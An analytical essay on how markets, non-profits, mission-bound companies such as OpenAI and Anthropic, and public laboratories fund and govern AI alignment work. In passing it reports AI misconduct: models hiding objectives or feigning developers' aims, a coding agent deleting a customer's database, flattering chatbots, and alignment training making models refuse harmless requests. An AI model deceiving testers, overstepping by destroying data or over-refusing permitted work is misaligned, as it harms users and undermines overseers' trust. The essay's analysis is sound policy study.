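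The Apollo post describes how a sincere company could drift away from safety work. It starts by selling safety tests to AI laboratories, which then ask for tests of their models' capabilities and for tasks on which to train them. These sell better than the safety tests, and the founders tell themselves that the extra income will pay for more safety work. That might be true, but the post expresses a worry about falling for such reasoning. Investors add to the pressure. In the discussion of *there should be more alignment driven startups*, a supporter of such companies concedes that founders may aim for what appeals to investors instead of what would do most good.

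Mawby and Landes accept that markets are "terrible at pricing safety" and that many start-ups will drift, but they think drift is often a useful correction to a bad plan. This relies too much on revenue as a test. Revenue measures whether customers want a product, so a company that abandons safety for a better-selling line will pass. The test works well for computer security, where a customer with poor protection suffers the break-in, but badly for an audit that a company buys to reassure other people.

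Insurers could be stricter customers for safety audits than AI companies are, because a lenient audit could leave them paying for a disaster. Trout proposes that governments require frontier companies to insure against catastrophes, so that insurers would demand minimum safety measures before covering them. This uses the profit motive, but only because a law creates the demand for insurance, and it works only for losses that insurers can afford.

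Some readers of Mawby and Landes' essay object to the whole approach because they think AI's visible faults slow its adoption, so a company that fixes them lets development speed up while the greater dangers remain. The reply in that discussion was that money and appeals to national security drive the race, with or without better alignment tools.

### Which problems buyers will pay to fix

Whether sales reward alignment depends on who notices a failure and who suffers from it.

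| Problem | Who notices | Who loses | Do sales reward a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A business chatbot invents facts | The buyer, within days | The buyer | Yes |
| A coding agent deletes a database | The buyer, at once | The buyer | Yes |
| A model hides its objectives from testers | Perhaps nobody | Developer, customers and public | Only if tests reveal it |
| A model slightly raises the chance of a man-made epidemic | Nobody until it happens | Mostly strangers | Hardly at all |
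| A chatbot flatters its users | Users, who may enjoy it | Users, later on | Often the reverse |
| A user makes a fake sexual image of a real person | The user, who asked for it | The person in the image | Not without legal pressure |

The market case is strong when failures are visible and hurt the buyer. A company has enough reason to fix them out of self-interest, and will probably hear about them from customers before any regulator does.

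When hidden failures become visible, buyers have a reason to pay for better monitoring. The Apollo post observes that since late 2024 researchers have found mild versions of failures that theorists had predicted, such as models that pretend to share their developers' aims. Ordinary users have seen failures too, as when a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's database. However, a buyer who stops seeing deception cannot tell whether the model has become honest or better at hiding it. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* calls on investors to back safety start-ups, but it expresses doubt that purely profit-driven solutions will deal with existential threats from misaligned systems, and it also calls for public investment and international cooperation.

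Better information helps much less when users want something that harms them or others. A user who enjoys flattery may keep choosing it after reading about the risks. A shop that tells its chatbot to recommend the most profitable product, a situation researchers have recreated in experiments, wants the model to obey at its customers' expense. In such cases, a developer does more harm by serving its buyers better, and stronger competition for those buyers increases the pressure to do so. To change the outcome, someone has to make the developer or the buyer pay for the harm, forbid the use, or run a developer that is willing to lose sales.

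## Non-profit laboratories and companies bound to a mission

A developer will find it easier to give up sales if nobody in charge gets richer from them. Non-profit laboratories rely on the non-distribution constraint, the legal rule that a non-profit may earn a surplus but may not pay it to the people who control it. Mission-bound companies keep their investors but give some control to people who have no share in the profits. OpenAI has tried both arrangements, and Anthropic has tried the second.

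### Why buyers might trust a non-profit

The American legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the best-known explanation of why non-profits exist in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). His explanation starts with purchases whose quality the buyer can't check. Someone who gives money to a famine charity is in effect buying food for strangers abroad, and never sees whether it arrives. A for-profit relief company could keep most of the money, and competition wouldn't stop it, because donors couldn't tell it apart from an honest rival. Hansmann called this "contract failure". The managers of a non-profit could also deliver less than they promised, but they have less reason to do so because they can't legally keep the savings.

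Hansmann applied the same reasoning to nursing homes and day care, where the person paying is often not the one receiving care. The constraint also has drawbacks. A non-profit can't sell shares, so it struggles to raise capital and grows slowly, and its managers have less reason to keep costs down.

Alignment fits this theory well when the user is the person at risk. Someone who confides in a chatbot for months can't inspect its training, which is partly why Lange compares developers to trustees. The theory fits much less well when the people at risk buy nothing. A person who might die in a man-made epidemic has no contract with an AI developer that could fail. The risk to that person is an externality, and non-profits cause externalities too. A charitable hospital can pollute a river, for example. A non-profit funded by selling coding agents would still have customers who didn't want to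 pay for tests for rare sabotage.

The constraint would still change the managers' choice. If a company spent a $50 million surplus on those tests, its owners would be giving up their own money. Managers of a non-profit with the same surplus couldn't take it home, so they would be giving up only other uses for it, such as a new building or a larger next model, though these might tempt them. The constraint reduces what managers would personally lose by protecting strangers, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to protect them.

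The reason to protect strangers has to come from the managers' convictions or from a donor. Hansmann's famine charity works because a donor pays for what a stranger receives. By the same logic, the best place for work that protects strangers is a laboratory funded by donations, though it will probably be short of capital.

### OpenAI's path from charity to company

OpenAI's founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that would not have to earn a return for shareholders. They announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI says it received only about $130 million in donations. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing, and they set up a subsidiary that could take investment.

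The subsidiary had a "capped profit". Its first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board kept control and could put the mission ahead of returns, but many of the employees it governed now held a stake in future profits and would get richer if the company grew.

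OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, and he returned to the job four days later. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) cites reports that safety concerns played a part in the dismissal, while *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review instead blamed a breakdown in trust. Because the motive is disputed, the episode is better evidence about whether directors who answer to no investor can enforce an unpopular decision than about how a board weighs safety against profit. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make some 770 employees stay, many of whom were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal soon left the board.

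In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and dropped the cap on profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the shares. Stokel-Walker reports that, under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained a promise that the company's directors would consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance the mission against shareholders' returns.

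The attorneys general could bargain for these terms because OpenAI had been a charity. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can go to court to enforce this. In a Delaware public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to balance the required interests, and if the company is listed they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Shareholders rarely complain that directors have neglected people outside the company. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the 2025 terms are stronger than earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mainly have handed out grants. OpenAI's ten years as a charity, at least in form, gave public officials a say in its structure that they do not have in its rivals' structures.

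Those terms depend on people with mixed loyalties. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill says "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors are more detached. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's meetings without a vote.

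The foundation also has a financial stake in the company. At OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, the foundation's shares were worth $130 billion, so a safety decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost the foundation $13 billion that it could have given away. Its directors can't keep that money for themselves, but they may want to run a larger charity. The company makes routine release decisions. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a group of staff makes recommendations and Altman or a designated alternative decides, so the committee has to overrule that decision if it disagrees.

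No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed the purpose for which it first raised money. Musk, an early donor, sued, alleging that Altman and others had turned a charity into a business for private gain. Gioino reports that former directors testified that Altman had misled them. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury found against Musk because he had brought the case too late.

### How Anthropic's trust works

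Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has never been a charity. Its founders added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees who elect some of the company's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the design as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Unlike most trusts, which exist to benefit named people, this one exists for a purpose, and the trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission.

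Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. The four trustees, none of whom became known through AI research, are Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

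Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 with five classes of shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describe them.

| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders | Yes | 49.9 per cent of the general vote, however many shares exist |
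| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors, one of them subject to approval |
| E | Employees | No | Certain specified protections |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, so the founders' single share can fill all three seats. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that the trust has had the right to elect the other four since February, so its majority did not come from the IPO. That majority is less secure than it looks because, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust can appoint or remove one of its four directors only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders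 are likely to control. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that the committee can refuse the trust's choice, or refuse to let it dismiss that director without cause, and put the matter to a vote of employees.

In a serious dispute, then, the trust and the founders could each count on three directors they had chosen. The seventh seat would go to someone acceptable to both sides or to the staff. OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's employees have similar reasons to want their company to grow.

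Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee, which can block one of the trust's choices.

The company cannot dilute the founders' share by selling more stock, and the founders keep it even if they give away almost all their other shares. A majority of the founders decides how it votes, and if they can't agree, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. After that, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, which slows a hostile takeover. The trust's share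 does not expire, so its relative power should grow as the founders leave.

Anthropic told investors that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can ask the company for information and receive advance notice of certain major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. To stop the release of a dangerous model, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that management leave such a decision to the board. OpenAI's foundation has stronger legal powers, since it can replace the whole board and its committee can halt a release directly. But Anthropic's trustees are more independent of profit, because they do not sit on the company's board and their trust does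 not depend on its shares for funding.

### Who can remove the trust

Morley and colleagues write that the original design also lets a supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority grows over time, on the reasoning that the company will need a firmer commitment as its technology becomes more powerful. Morley and colleagues give no percentages.

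The company's charter did not contain this power either. Before the flotation, loops found that the charter let shareholders convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. Any power to overrule the trust therefore had to be in the trust's private agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October 2026. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, also complained about this secrecy two weeks later, when Anthropic was already courting investors.

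Secrecy matters here because the trust's independence depends on how easily others can remove the trust. If 60 per cent of the votes were enough, the trustees would have to avoid annoying any large group of investors, whereas if it took 90 per cent, they could usually ignore such groups.

The flotation weakened outside investors. Previously the preferred shareholders, who were mostly investors, elected one director, and the common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. The founders' share now decides all three seats. Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent after the sale, before a small further dilution, but they can't vote on general matters. If the power to remove the trust depends on the general vote, all the ordinary shareholders together would have only 49.9 per cent, so investors could not remove the trust without the founders. Mowshowitz expects the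 founders to run Anthropic indefinitely.

The people with the most power therefore have a large financial stake. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each has promised to give away 80 per cent of that stake. The promise weakens the personal motive for profit but doesn't remove it, because the remaining fifth would be worth about $4 billion, and a higher share price would mean more money for the causes they support.

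### Whether guardians should be removable

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that OpenAI and Anthropic share a built-in conflict because each raises billions from investors who want a profit, then lets self-appointed guardians decide how much of that profit to sacrifice. They use the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's as a warning.

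When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. The board chose its own members, and Unilever could not easily remove them. In 2021 the board refused to renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts followed, seven American states sold pension holdings worth almost $1 billion, and Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion within months. Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had tried to prevent, and later spun off its ice cream business.

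Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who dismissed Altman thought he could not be trusted to run the company safely, Fried told Gioino, but he ended up still in charge and they were gone. On this view, guardians whom nobody can remove are likely to go too far and lose their influence, and Anthropic's arrangement is better because its trustees know that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. The trustees can influence the company's direction, but will back down before investors revolt.

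The weakness in this argument is that investors are most likely to revolt when the mission costs them the most, which is also when the public most needs the trustees to hold firm. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test will come when public benefit conflicts with profit. Trustees who always back down in time would protect the mission only when doing so cost investors fairly little. Fried could answer that a little protection is better than a defeat like the one in 2023. Whether that answer is right depends on how often small interventions are enough. A trust limited to them might get a release delayed by a month for more tests, but it could not shelve a model worth tens of billions of dollars.

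Unilever changed the licence and then left the ice cream business, and OpenAI's staff threatened to resign, so neither needed a formal power to remove the guardians. A clause that lets investors dissolve the trust may matter less than Fried supposes, because people who control the money or the labour can often get round guardians without one. The Harvard analysis also dates from May 2026, before the flotation left investors with so few votes. If founders now decide whether the trust survives, the restraint it imposes depends on their patience instead of investors'. By Fried's count only three companies have had guardians of this sort, and Anthropic's have yet to face a serious dispute with investors.

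Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor, reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a report for the AI Now Institute. The report compares Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation, with Anthropic and with OpenAI in its successive forms. All of them promise to benefit humanity, but Lévesque judges that all resolve any tension "in favor of financial interest". Lévesque attributes this to the cost of frontier AI, which forces the companies to keep raising money whatever their legal form.

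The companies answer that the tension is smaller than critics think. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders believe safety and commercial success go together, since the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said at the flotation that an obsession with safety had been part of the company from the start. But Anthropic would not need a trust if safety and profit always went together, so its founders evidently expected the two to conflict at some point.

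Lévesque's conclusion is too sweeping, because a company that always chose money would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, which Anthropic refused. But Anthropic's management made that decision, so it is little evidence about the trust. The record of guardians is closer to what Lévesque describes, since the best-known attempt by an AI company's guardians to overrule its management lasted four days.

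Legal form can still help managers who want to put the mission first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. It was so far above what advisers thought the company was worth that the directors could not lawfully have refused, even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests. The law protects them if they refuse such an offer, but it does little to make them refuse.

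Lévesque's comparison also can't separate the effect of legal form from the effect of needing money, because every company in it is trying to stay at the frontier. A laboratory that doesn't try to match their spending is better evidence of what a non-profit can do.

### Laboratories that live mainly on gifts and grants

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a non-profit in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014 to do AI research for the common good. It is best known for its Olmo language models. Along with the weights, Ai2 publishes the training data, the code and versions of the model from different stages of training, whereas most developers of open-weight models publish little besides the weights. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has up to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models.

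This openness allows experiments that outsiders can't do on Claude or ChatGPT. A researcher who suspects that one set of human ratings taught a model to flatter its users can remove those ratings, repeat the last stage of training and see whether the flattery declines. Ai2 gives the materials to anyone for free, which a company that depended on selling its models would find harder to justify.

Allen's fortune paid for most of Ai2's early work. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia promised a further $152 million over five years for a project, led by Ai2, to build open models for science. Nvidia, which profits when others buy more chips, promised $77 million of that. The total is large for academic research but small compared with spending at frontier AI companies. Anthropic's operations cost about $190 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the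 whole five-year award would have covered about 19 hours of them.

LawZero is smaller and works specifically on safety. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. The donors included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and the grantmakers Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute. Bengio thinks training AI agents to achieve goals risks teaching them to deceive people who get in the way. LawZero wants to build a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. It would propose explanations of what it observes and estimate how likely they are to be true.

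One use of the Scientist AI would be as a guardrail on other systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The project is a good example of the exploratory work that Trout suspects companies neglect, and it is motivated by doubts about the agents that companies are competing to sell. At its launch, LawZero had a research plan and a theoretical case for the design, but no large working system.

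LawZero's budget is a serious obstacle. Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it monitors, and $30 million is far less than it costs to build a leading model from scratch. LawZero planned to begin with open-weight models, which would save most of that cost but make its work depend on what other developers release. To go further, it would need much larger gifts or government money. Even a successful guardrail would protect the public only if the companies that run agents installed it, either voluntarily or because a law required them to.

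## The case for public-sector AI development

Taxes can pay for alignment work that neither customers nor donors will fund. Markets supply too little safety knowledge because it is a public good, but a government can spend on behalf of everyone who benefits, as it does with basic physics. Supporters of public AI also argue that a public laboratory can publish training data and failed experiments that a company would keep from its rivals. Citizens can hold a public provider to account through elections and courts, whereas most people have no say in what OpenAI or Anthropic does.

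In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski illustrates what private control allows with a policy Anthropic adopted in 2026, under which its product could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make. Konwinski wants a "research commons" funded by public and charitable money. Chatham House also wants public AI to exist alongside private AI, not to replace it.

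The public-good argument supports public funding for safety research, but it doesn't establish who should do the research. Governments pay private firms to build roads, and they could pay AI companies to do alignment research in the same way.

### When a government should do the work itself

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor, using prisons as the main example. If a contract could specify everything the government wanted, the choice wouldn't matter. But no contract can cover every situation, and a prison company could hire cheaper guards without breaching its contract. Whoever controls the prison decides what happens in the situations the contract doesn't cover.

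In their model, a manager puts effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cost-cutting saves *c*(*e*) but does *b*(*e*) of damage to quality, while improvements are worth β(*i*). Society gains *c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + β(*i*), minus the effort. The manager's share of that gain depends on who is in control:

- A private contractor keeps all the savings and bears none of the damage. To get paid for an improvement, the contractor has to negotiate with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximises *c*(*e*) + ½β(*i*) − *e* − *i*.
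- A public employee needs permission for either kind of change, so the damage counts in the negotiation. But the government could replace the employee and still use part of the idea. If λ is the fraction that it would lose, the employee gets half of that fraction, and maximises (λ/2)[*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + β(*i*)] − *e* − *i*.

The contractor cuts costs too hard and does too little to improve quality. The employee does too little of both.

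An example with invented numbers shows when each is better. Suppose cost-cutting saves 20√*e* and improvements are worth 20√*i*, with all amounts in millions of pounds, and λ is 0.5.

| Quality lost per £1 saved | Best possible gain | Gain with contractor | Gain with public employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25p | 156 | 125 | 68 |
| 75p | 106 | 25 | 46 |

The contractor puts £100 million of effort into cost-cutting in both cases, because it doesn't bear the loss of quality. In this example, public provision becomes the better choice once each pound saved removes about 63p worth of quality.

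AI companies mostly sell to customers other than the state, but Hart and colleagues point out that a regulation is also a kind of incomplete contract. Suppose a law requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities. A company could comply by running easier tests, or by testing for a week instead of a month. The savings would be small next to the harm from missing a serious danger, so under Hart and colleagues' model, public testers would be the better choice.

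Research into new alignment methods depends more on ideas, and the model's case for government is weaker there. A public employee with a promising idea needs approval to pursue it and gets little of the reward. In the model, only a public employee nobody can replace (λ = 1) has as much reason to improve quality as a contractor does. Leading alignment researchers may be nearly that hard to replace, but this strengthens their incentives only if their employer can bargain with them over pay, which civil-service salary scales usually prevent.

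*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a later reply to the model, attributes public managers' weak incentives to softer budgets instead. A manager who expects the government to cover overspending has less reason to avoid it. On this account, hiring irreplaceable people would not solve the problem.

Hart and colleagues also find that private supply works perfectly if customers can judge quality and suppliers compete at every level of quality. That supports relying on the market to correct faults that customers can see, but not hidden ones.

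### Switzerland's Apertus

Apertus shows what a public laboratory can build with a modest budget. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They released the first version in September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Apertus is part of the wider Swiss AI Initiative, which has computing time and a grant of 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028.

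Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, trained both models on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) from 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of them in languages other than English. They used only openly available data. They also removed websites whose owners had told AI crawlers to keep out by January 2025, even from copies of the web that others had made earlier. To stop the models from learning whole passages word for word and reciting them, they used a method called Goldfish, which leaves some tokens out of the training score.

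The larger model was trained on up to 4,096 chips of Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752. The main run took about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost about $15 million.

In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which can also interpret images and sound and has an optional reasoning mode. The team built it by continuing to train the original models, adding about 4 trillion tokens for the smaller and 2 trillion for the larger (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). The logged training runs took about 2 million chip-hours. The team has released 16 small models under the name Apertus Mini, and plans Apertus 2.0 for 2027.

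Xu and colleagues compared the larger model with other open models, all with reasoning switched off. Olmo comes from the non-profit Ai2 and Gemma from Google. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 (70 billion) | Apertus 1.5 (70 billion) | Olmo 3.1 (32 billion) | Gemma 4 (31 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 44.7 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 84.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 96.4 |
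| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 77.8 |

Apertus improved a lot in a year but still trails Gemma on all of these tests, including the one about Switzerland, even though it has more than twice as many parameters. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports the view of Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, that truly open developers have to leave out some data and that this lowers performance. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ai2 also publishes its data and its Olmo model does better than Apertus in mathematics and programming. Apertus is trained on far more languages, which may account for some of the difference.

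For alignment researchers, the models' openness matters more than their scores. The Apertus team published a charter of the values it wants the models to follow, and released versions from successive stages of post-training. The smaller model's score for agreement with the charter rose from 33 to 67 between the first and last of these stages. Xu and colleagues also report that the alignment stages made both models refuse many more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Excessive caution can therefore arise in a laboratory without a commercial incentive, and outsiders can download the versions from before and after the alignment stages to study how it happened.

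Published information can still be unclear. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the general information section of the official summary of the model's training data 82 out of 100 for completeness but only 48 for clarity.

Ibrahim reports more than four million downloads of Apertus and at least 70 known uses outside the project. The canton of Ticino chose it to translate administrative documents, including sensitive ones from its migration office. Liip, a Zurich software agency, had not used Apertus for clients because it thought the model wasn't ready. One engineer whose firm works with Apertus estimated that the first version launched about two years behind the best American models.

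Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus aims to provide trustworthy AI that others can build on, not to compete with companies' frontier models. That is a reasonable aim for a translation service, but it limits what Apertus can do for safety, because researchers can't use it to study dangers that appear only in much more capable systems.

The project also has no mass-market product from which to learn how people use the model. In September 2026 its researchers agreed a deal with the Swiss software company Proton (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026). Users of Proton's assistant can volunteer feedback, which the researchers will use to improve Apertus.

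### Public computing for researchers

A government can buy chips and let researchers decide how to use them, instead of building a model itself. In the United States, a federal task force proposed a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2023, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later, relying partly on gifts from industry, including $30 million of computing and other support from Nvidia and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. In 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million over five years for a permanent operating centre, a small fraction of what the task force had proposed.

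European governments have spent more. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which give researchers and small companies computing time and technical help. The European Commission also announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, to be built with private investors.

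National machines are much smaller than that. The newest part of France's Jean Zay, the public supercomputer on which volunteers trained BLOOM, has 1,456 advanced chips. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) puts that part's capacity at 12.75 million chip-hours a year. Training Lucie, a French model with 7 billion parameters, used about 5 per cent of that, and a run the size of Apertus's main one would take nearly half. Many projects need far less. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026), a study of ways to compress very small models, used about 2,020 chip-hours under an AI factory grant.

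Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in July 2025, with 5,448 chips and a budget of £225 million. The government promised to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030 and set aside about £1 billion for it.

Most of these programmes serve every branch of AI, and often other sciences too, so they help with alignment only if alignment researchers get a share of the machines. More chips also don't give researchers access to closed models such as Claude.

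### Grants for alignment research

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also funds alignment research. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some researchers also get free computing power. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with 60 projects chosen in eight countries.

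Grants avoid part of the problem in Hart and colleagues' model. The institute picks the subjects that need work, while the researchers stay outside the civil service and can build a reputation on their ideas. But some of the money comes from the industry, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total, and contributions from Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects were selected. Even so, a fund seeking another contribution has some reason to avoid projects that would embarrass a donor.

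Other public money also funds AI safety research. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which set out to develop mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely. Canada promised its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years. These sums are useful for theoretical research and experiments on small models, but they would not pay for one frontier training run.

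### What a "CERN for AI" could mean

Since 1954, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has let governments share machines that none of them wanted to pay for alone. Its founding treaty bars military work and requires it to make its results public. People who want a "CERN for AI" have proposed at least three different institutions.

The version of a "CERN for AI" closest to the original CERN is an open research centre. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes AI datasets, petitioned for a centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips that would produce open-source models. CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, has also campaigned for a shared facility. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank the Centre for Future Generations, sets out a more ambitious plan to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, with tighter controls on sensitive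 results and an estimated cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. An open centre would need money, chips and electricity, but it would not require a treaty with China or changes to how companies operate. The main danger is that it could publish a powerful model that nobody could then withdraw.

Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), discuss an institute that would do only safety research. It would cost much less because it could study companies' models instead of training its own. The companies would have to grant it deep access, and it would need security good enough to stop the models from leaking. Ho and colleagues worry that it could draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence a model before its release.

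*Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most radical version, a single developer for the whole world. Member states would run one secure laboratory and ban everyone else from developing the most advanced AI. Only this version would end the race, including the part driven by rivalry between states. It would need the United States and China to agree, inspectors to track large collections of chips, and governments to close or absorb the frontier work of companies worth trillions of dollars. It would also concentrate power even more than the present system does, and nobody outside the laboratory could check its mistakes by building a comparable model.

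Governments have so far built much smaller projects. In November 2025 the European Commission launched a pilot called RAISE, partly in response to calls for a CERN for AI. It has €107 million to help scientists use and develop AI, about 0.3 per cent of the think tank's three-year estimate.

### Whether governments would do it well

Public projects often move slowly, and a change of government can stop them. In 2023 Britain's Conservative government promised Edinburgh an £800 million supercomputer. The Labour government shelved it in August 2024, then revived it the following June with up to £750 million in funding. But public projects can also move quickly. Isambard-AI went from announcement to full operation in under two years.

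Pay is a more persistent problem. In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, while Anthropic advertised some at $315,000 or more, excluding shares. The institute has still recruited people from leading laboratories, so some researchers will accept lower pay to work for the public. But a public frontier laboratory would need hundreds of such researchers, along with engineers who may care less about the mission.

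For political reasons, governments can also change what a laboratory studies. When ministers renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration renamed the institute's American counterpart that June and gave it more work on competitiveness and national security. Elected governments are entitled to set priorities, but these changes removed subjects that many ethics researchers regard as part of alignment. If a government owned a widely used model, it could also train the model to favour the government's own politics.

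Hart and colleagues' result assumes that the government acts in the public interest. They warn that politicians who want to reward supporters with jobs will keep too much work in public hands, while corrupt politicians will privatise too much because they can collect larger bribes from a private owner. Either motive could harm public AI development. A minister might put a computing centre in a marginal constituency or sell public data cheaply to a friendly company.

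Security agencies have aims that may conflict with public safety. An agency that discovers how to break into a rival's AI system may want to keep the method secret and use it, even though the public may be safer if developers learn of the flaw and fix it. A state laboratory would also find it harder than Anthropic did to refuse to supply the Pentagon with a model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. CERN's ban on military work offers a precedent, but armies are more interested in AI than in particle physics.

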